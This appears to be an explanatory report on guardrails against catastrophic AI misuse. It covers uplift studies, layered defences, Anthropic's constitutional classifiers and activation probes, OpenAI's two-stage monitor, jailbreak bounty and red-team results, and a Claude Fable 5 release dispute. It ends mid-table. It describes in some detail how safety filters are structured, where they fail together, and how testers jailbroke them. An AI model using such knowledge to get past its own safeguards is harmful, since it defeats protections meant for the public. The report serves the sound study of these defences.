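# Guardrails against catastrophic misuse of advanced AI models, and the duty to build them in before release

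## What catastrophic misuse is and where guardrails can be placed

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause mass death or damage on a comparable scale, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a country's power grid. Guardrails, which many companies call safeguards, are measures developers take to make such misuse harder. Developers can build them into the model, by training it to decline certain requests, or put them around it, as a filter or an identity check. Developers, researchers and lawmakers have to work out what these measures look like in practice, whether they work against people who try to get past them, and who has a duty to build them in before a model is released.

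Most of the harm that people do with AI falls outside this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. This everyday misuse is bad for its victims but limited in scale. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, likewise counts only severe, large-scale scenarios, such as someone making and using a bioweapon. The line is harder to draw in cybersecurity, because the skill of finding flaws in software is useful to petty thieves, saboteurs and engineers who want to repair those flaws.

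The definition also excludes cases where a model acts against its developer's wishes without a malicious person directing it, which Bengio and colleagues class as malfunctions. In misuse, the model does what a malicious user asks. Some monitoring tools help against both problems.

### How much current models help

Uplift is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available tools, usually the internet. Few people have measured it directly. A study of weapons-making could break the law or a treaty, so researchers mostly use harmless stand-in tasks.

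In biology, uplift looks large when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for hard problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. The study had only 57 participants, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. Almost 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' guardrails.

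In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants had the internet, and the other half also had the best models of the day, with safety filters off. Four of the 77 people in the model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group. With only nine successes, the study could reveal only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

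That trial's result could mean that text cannot teach hands-on skill, or that the models of 2025 gave poor advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found support for the second explanation in the participants' transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right materials for one task, of whom only 12 then succeeded in the lab. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. By their final attempt, only 29 were using both the right materials and the right method, which makes the success rate 41%, about double what the first count implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the rest. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest path to biological harm needs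 only basic lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues think a trial with newer models could find more uplift, but no one has run one yet.

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. On December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute, a British government body, had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), an article on a news site, points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also ran both models with their cyber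 guardrails off, so the result shows what those guardrails have to prevent but does not establish what a member of the public could do.

This is part of a continuing trend. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend too. The exact rate is uncertain because the tasks are narrow and few of them are long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also clearly sees capability rising, as shown by the title of its 2026 publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

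### From training data to answer

Suppose someone asks a model to help make a pathogen spread more easily. The developer's first chance to prevent a useful answer comes when preparing the text the model will learn from. A model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, as it processes enormous quantities of text. Through data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from that text so that the model never learns their contents. A longer Frontier Model Forum report on such measures describes two limits. Much of the same knowledge supports vaccine research, so removing a lot of it makes the model less useful to honest users. A model can also gain a dangerous ability by combining documents that look harmless individually.

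The next guardrail is refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of declined requests and rewards the kinds of answer that human or automated raters prefer, until the model itself declines the question about the pathogen. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its guardrails, can still bring it out. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can add skills but can also remove refusals quickly and cheaply.

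The developer can also control who uses the model. It can vet users, with checks that range from blocking sanctioned countries to verifying a researcher's identity and institution. In a staged release, the developer gives access to vetted users first, then to the public, and possibly publishes the weights later, watching for problems along the way. Both measures hinder legitimate users, and a determined person may evade a location check.

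A classifier can score a request for danger and block it before the model answers. A second classifier can do the same to the answer before the user sees it. Stricter settings block more harmless requests (false positives), which in this field are often ordinary questions from biologists. Account monitoring works more slowly. The developer looks across a user's conversations for a pattern that no single message shows, and can close the account. However, a persistent scientist's conversations may look similar to an attacker's, and closer surveillance reduces every user's privacy.

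All of this assumes that the request passes through the developer's own service. Whoever holds the weights can run the model elsewhere and alter it, so protecting the weight files from theft is also a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

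Few developers apply every layer at full strength to every model. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to adding stronger guardrails. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protection because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

### Why layers fail together

Because each of these measures lets some misuse through, developers combine them, which safety engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces its use to fields such as nuclear power and links it to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

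Layering guardrails is appealing because it can greatly reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

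Independence carries the whole weight of that result. Imagine that nine dangerous requests in ten are easy to recognise and each layer misses only 2% of them, while the tenth is hard and each layer misses it 82% of the time. Every layer still misses 10% on average (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). Even if the layers fail independently within each kind of request, the stack performs far worse:

| Number of layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if one request in ten is hard for every layer |
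|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.5% |

A fourth layer barely reduces the misses, though it should have cut them tenfold. Real attackers get through more often because they don't send a random mix of requests. Someone who has found out which requests are hard to catch will send only those, and will get through three layers 55% of the time.

Measurements suggest that real guardrails behave more like the right-hand column. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that seven safeguards tested around a language model did not fail independently. Some harmful requests were hard for all of them, and the difficulty of the request explained 71% or 83% of the overlap in failures between pairs of safeguards, depending on the statistical method. The experiment could not establish whether similar designs add further overlap. The attacks also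 targeted each safeguard separately, so the results do not predict how an attacker would fare against the full stack.

Software engineers encountered the same problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write separate versions of one program in the hope that their errors would differ. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models also share errors. In a test across twelve models, a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Shared errors matter for guardrails wherever a developer uses one language model to check another, especially a closely related one.

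The Frontier Model Forum asks for layers of safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". A second text filter trained on much the same examples as the first adds little protection. An identity check is more likely to catch what the first filter misses because it does not depend on the wording of the request. A measure outside the developer's control, such as a DNA supplier's screening of orders for dangerous sequences, is also more likely to do so.

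### What publication of the weights removes

People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source" because the training data and code usually stay private. Publishing the weights lets researchers study the model directly, hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company, and groups that can't afford to train a leading model adapt one to their own language. But it also removes most of the layers described above.

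| Guardrail | Where it acts | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before and during training | Remains, though further training can put knowledge back |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | Travels with the copy, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Vetting of users | At the developer's service | Vanishes |
| Input and output classifiers | Around the model | Vanish, unless whoever runs the copy chooses to install some |
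| Account monitoring | At the developer's service | Vanishes |
| Security of the weights | Around the stored files | Has nothing left to protect |

The protection that remains depends on tamper resistance, the degree to which a guardrail survives fine-tuning or other changes to the weights. Of the two guardrails left, data filtering looks more promising, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests it in combination with a further defence inside the model. Refusal training is less resistant to tampering, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this weakness also affects closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them.

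A company that finds a flaw in the filter around its closed model can fix it for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix, so any guardrail has to work on the day of release. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should therefore test such a model more thoroughly before release, taking into account what people could turn it into by fine-tuning.

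How much protection to demand also depends on what models and tools are already available. Many proposals judge an open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what those already allow. This avoids blaming developers for dangers that already exist, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. Guardrails on closed models also lose value once another developer offers similar abilities without them. Bengio and colleagues also leave open who should be responsible for harm when someone else has altered the model after its release.

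## Filters that screen conversations: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's two-stage monitor

Anthropic and OpenAI both place classifiers around their closed models to block help with biological and chemical weapons, because refusal training alone stops too few determined people. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked just 14% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts when it relied only on its training. Anthropic also had a policy reason to improve on that, since it could release models above a certain level of danger only with adequate safeguards, as it explained in a post about the same work (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

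### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while the permitted content includes high-school chemistry, common medicines and the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential because the filters refuse too many harmless requests without it.

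Next, Anthropic uses a language model without refusal training to turn the rules into training examples. The model writes requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Staff automatically create variations by translating the examples, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add harmless requests from contractors so that the training data includes ordinary use. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

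Anthropic then fine-tunes two language models on this material, an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for answers. The output classifier's task is harder because users see an answer a few words at a time, so the service can't wait for the end before judging it. After every token (a word or part of one), this classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the service stops the answer.

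Training has to account for the rule that one high score ends the answer. Anthropic first counts the estimate at each token separately, which keeps training stable, then gradually replaces it with the highest estimate so far, *p = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)*, where *t* is the current token. A false alarm early in a harmless answer then counts as an error at every later token too, which reflects its effect in real use, where it would cut off the rest of the answer.

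### The first version and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws, it invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

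None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report had answers to five questions, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues also think the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so their answers scored better than they deserved.

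The prototype was impractical as a product, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic therefore built a system that needed less computing, had a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference small enough to be chance. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the same methods led to refusals on about 1.74% of real traffic. The 3,000-plus hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the system that produced the 0.38-point increase.

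In February 2025, Anthropic opened testing to the public by putting a guarded model online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight until the last two days, when four participants did, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case.

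Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would have had more than a week.

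### Judging the whole exchange

Further tests exposed a flaw in the 2025 design, which scored requests and answers separately. Many dangerous exchanges look harmless if one reads only the request or only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 of these in Anthropic's implementation of the 2025 design, and four worked on all eight questions.

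Some of these attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A person who gets past the filter may therefore get worse advice. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

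Anthropic's first change was an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the answer is written. Testers found vulnerabilities in it at less than half the earlier rate, but it needed 50% more computing than the two separate filters. To reduce the computing, Anthropic added a lighter classifier that scores every exchange first and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the exchange classifier.

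The arrangement works because a false alarm at the first stage does little harm. If the small classifier wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the second stage checks it again and the student usually gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore make the first stage very sensitive without annoying many users. The first stage has to be that sensitive because any dangerous exchange it misses never reaches the second.

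### Reading the model's activations

The final version replaces the small first-stage classifier with something cheaper still. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers at every token, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a danger score. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together and converts the total into a probability:

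*p = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and *σ* a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a typical model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model with almost no extra computation.

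Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same three sentences and only one later turns to weapons. Training the score at every token to match the exchange's label would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

Anthropic made two changes to deal with this. It averages the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. It also gives each position in the text its own weight in training:

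*weight at token t = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)*

In this formula, *zₜ* is the averaged raw score at token *t*, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and *τ* sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless opening of a dangerous exchange hardly counts because its scores are low. Training heavily penalises a high score in a harmless exchange. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testing, and roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That was almost as good as the separate classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

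In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second stage. There, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scores the exchange again, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This makes the two stages less likely to fail together, even though Anthropic trained both on the same kind of examples. They can still fail together because their scores partly agree.

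| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe (final version) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

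Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold cut in computing compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the 2025 design, the cut is about 29-fold. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The claimed drop in refusals needs a similar correction. In a trial from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the final version flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But its own implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

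### What 1,736 hours of testing established

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, no tester found a way to get all eight questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gave. Detail here means the score on a checklist of key information, which a language model drew up for each question from an unguarded model's answers.

But one attack, which took 30 hours to find, reached that level on at least six of the eight questions. Early in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain. Six out of eight is a majority, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring success on all eight.

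The choice of testers matters too. They were participants in a bounty programme with a top reward of $35,000. Participants in the same programme had failed to get all eight answers from the previous version, the cascade without a probe, but outside experts then found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no result from such experts for the final version. A government or a well-funded group would probably be more like those experts than like the bounty participants.

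The evidence that the final version is harder to break than the 2025 design is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the rate for the 2025 design, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming each discovery was independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions along the way. The final version is probably harder to break, since the newer designs all did better, but one discovery is too few to establish by how much.

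Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row and couldn't check them. A filter that blocks two answers out of eight may be a serious obstacle for a novice. But a trained biologist who is stuck on a single step needs only one answer. Their test wasn't designed with such experts in mind, so its results offer little reassurance about them.

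### Who gets blocked

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks one exchange in 2,000. Nearly all of those blocks may still be mistakes, because dangerous requests are so rare. The following example uses invented numbers, except for the 0.05%.

Imagine a service that handles 10 million exchanges, of which one in a million is truly dangerous. That makes 10 dangerous exchanges. The filter blocks 0.05% of the total, or 5,000. Even if it catches all 10 dangerous exchanges, the other 4,990 blocks are false positives, which is 99.8% of them. The share stays high when danger is much more common:

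| Dangerous exchanges (invented) | Number in 10 million | Total blocks at 0.05% | False positives if the filter catches every dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 4,990 (99.8%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 4,900 (98%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) |

The filter can still be worth using, because most people would accept an occasional wrongly refused question if it stopped someone from making a weapon. But a block is very weak evidence that the user is dangerous. In the first row, the filter blocks 499 honest exchanges for every dangerous one, so a company that closed accounts after a single block would mostly shut out honest users.

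The refusal rate is also a poor measure of safety. In this example, it would be the same if the filter missed all 10 dangerous exchanges and blocked 5,000 harmless ones. Measuring what the filter misses requires testing it with known attacks.

False positives also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 filters raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. An average over all users may therefore understate how often the filters block a toxicologist's legitimate questions.

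### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI adopted a two-stage system before Anthropic did, and the two companies' first stages checked for different things. OpenAI announced in its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system for that agent and for GPT-5 began with a fast classifier that determined only whether a conversation was about a high-risk subject, such as biology. If it was, a second monitor that used more compute examined the conversation.

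Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of danger, which are harder to recognise than a subject. OpenAI's first stage filters by topic, so it should be more reliable when a request is plainly about biology but its purpose is hidden. However, it also sends ordinary biology homework to the second stage. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two approaches on the same traffic.

OpenAI has since extended the system. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes monitoring for cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical weapons. The first stage now includes topic classifiers that use the model's activations, alongside updated versions of the older ones. If any classifier flags a conversation, it goes to the second stage, where a language model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a detailed list of threats. The model decides which category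 the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

For riskier uses, OpenAI adds another set of activation classifiers, introduced with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest the model is about to write something harmful, the service pauses the answer. A separate check then either blocks it or lets it continue. A user who triggers a false alarm may notice only a short delay, whereas Anthropic's 2025 design would have ended the answer.

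The monitor also blocks some help that the model's own training permits. OpenAI's examples include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and improving a method of growing a toxin. Both could be part of honest research, so vetted organisations can get wider access. OpenAI keeps monitoring them and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Accounts that repeatedly seek such help can face further review, tighter limits or a ban. Looking for a pattern is sensible because many single blocks are probably mistakes.

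SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards before release. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio tested biology requests and Anthropic measured everyday traffic.

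OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. An episode this autumn showed why it is also worth testing them separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's next model that, with the outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. With all the production safeguards on, every variant refused these requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

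The classifiers had thus compensated for a failure inside the model, as a second layer should. But anyone who tested only the finished product would have recorded perfect refusals and missed that the classifiers alone were producing them. The same failure in a model with published weights would have left no protection on that task.

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. For GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for them. During tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they received feedback about where the system had blocked them.

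### How long a specialist needs

If every filter will eventually fail, the time it takes to break one is a useful measure. The UK AI Security Institute has measured this for systems from several developers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

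In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk in December 2025, Xander Davies of the institute said that the time needed to break some models' safeguards had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months. The gains were uneven across topics. Breaking the safeguards on biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A model that is well defended against questions about pathogens can therefore still produce abusive text within minutes of its release.

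Developers differed almost as much as subjects did. Davies said the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the improvement to companies' deliberate work on safeguards. A developer that doesn't invest in filters therefore can't count on its models becoming harder to break as they become more capable.

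Seven hours is only one working day for a specialist, and once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. But the institute's testers are unusually skilled, and many of the people these filters are meant to stop would need far longer or give up. The developer of a closed model can also use the time to notice repeated attempts and change the filter. Developers of open-weight models can't do this, and Davies found those models about 15 times easier to compromise.

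## Claude Fable 5: released with filters, withdrawn by government order, released again

In June 2026, Anthropic put its most capable model on public sale, relying on filters of this kind. Three days later, the US government ordered restrictions that led the company to withdraw the model, and customers regained access on July 1. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The dispute was about a single reported bypass and how serious a bypass has to be before a developer should withdraw a model from all users.

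### One model under two names

This history begins in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and chain them into working attacks by itself. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave vetted organisations access to the model so they could repair their own software before attackers found the flaws.

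Glasswing grew quickly from 12 American technology and finance companies, adding about 40 American software companies, Herrera and Nolan report. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, it quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the public release.

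On June 9, Anthropic released the next model in two versions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cyber filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry filters lifted but the cyber filters still on. This is trusted access, in which a developer removes a guardrail only for vetted users and only in their field.

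This arrangement depends on keeping the weights private, because anyone with the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the unguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

### Fallback and the safety margin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a filter like the one the company had developed for weapons questions, with an activation probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic adapted the filter to hacking by training it on examples of harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because widespread abuse would depend on them.

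When the filter flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic calls this fallback. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason by default, though they can choose automatic fallback. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore often gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes it easier for Anthropic to justify a strict filter.

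Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter scores requests from 0 to 100 and that truly dangerous ones score at least 60. If the filter blocked only scores of 60 or more, a jailbreak that lowered a request's score by 20 points would let some dangerous requests through. If it blocked scores of 30 or more, the same jailbreak would fail on every dangerous request, because even the mildest would still score 40. The jailbreak would work only on requests that had scored between 30 and 50, which were probably harmless. The drawback is that the filter would also block honest users' requests that scored between 30 and 60.

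Anthropic later published the categories behind the cyber filter:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
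| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the skill. In the high-risk category, they often differ in whether they have permission to attack the system, which a filter can't determine from the request.

At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, but Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

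### What the filters held back

Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability with the guardrails off. Opus 4.8's results give a rough idea of what a Fable 5 user could get after a fallback, although Opus 4.8 normally has its own cyber guardrails.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| Progress towards full exploits in Chrome's V8 engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
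| Open-source targets where the model could at least corrupt memory by writing to it | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

The gap is widest in turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.8 was almost as good at reproducing a flaw that someone had described, but it produced a working Firefox exploit only a tenth as often. This matters for the later dispute because Amazon's researchers mostly obtained a list of flaws.

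Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offered no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because the filters triggered across all its cyber tests. On the V8 test, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model usually worked for a while before the filter intervened. This delay is a weakness of judging long tasks by their pattern, although the early steps of an attack often look most like ordinary debugging.

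The UK AI Security Institute also tested early versions of the unguarded model. The model took over one simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It did not complete an attack on a similar network with basic security measures, or on a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had successfully attacked in three of ten attempts. None of these simulations included human defenders.

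Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Its policy sets a higher capability threshold for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach that threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise about protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that expertise no longer matters when people use the model, but the result explains why Anthropic did not want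 to rely on its older, narrower weapons filter.

### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic had several outside groups attack the cyber filters. Most tested a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar guardrails instead of Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber filters | A few hours, then about two more days | Got answers to single hacking questions within hours; later got several steps of an attack on some attempts, but no reliable way through a complete long task |
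| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one simpler task |
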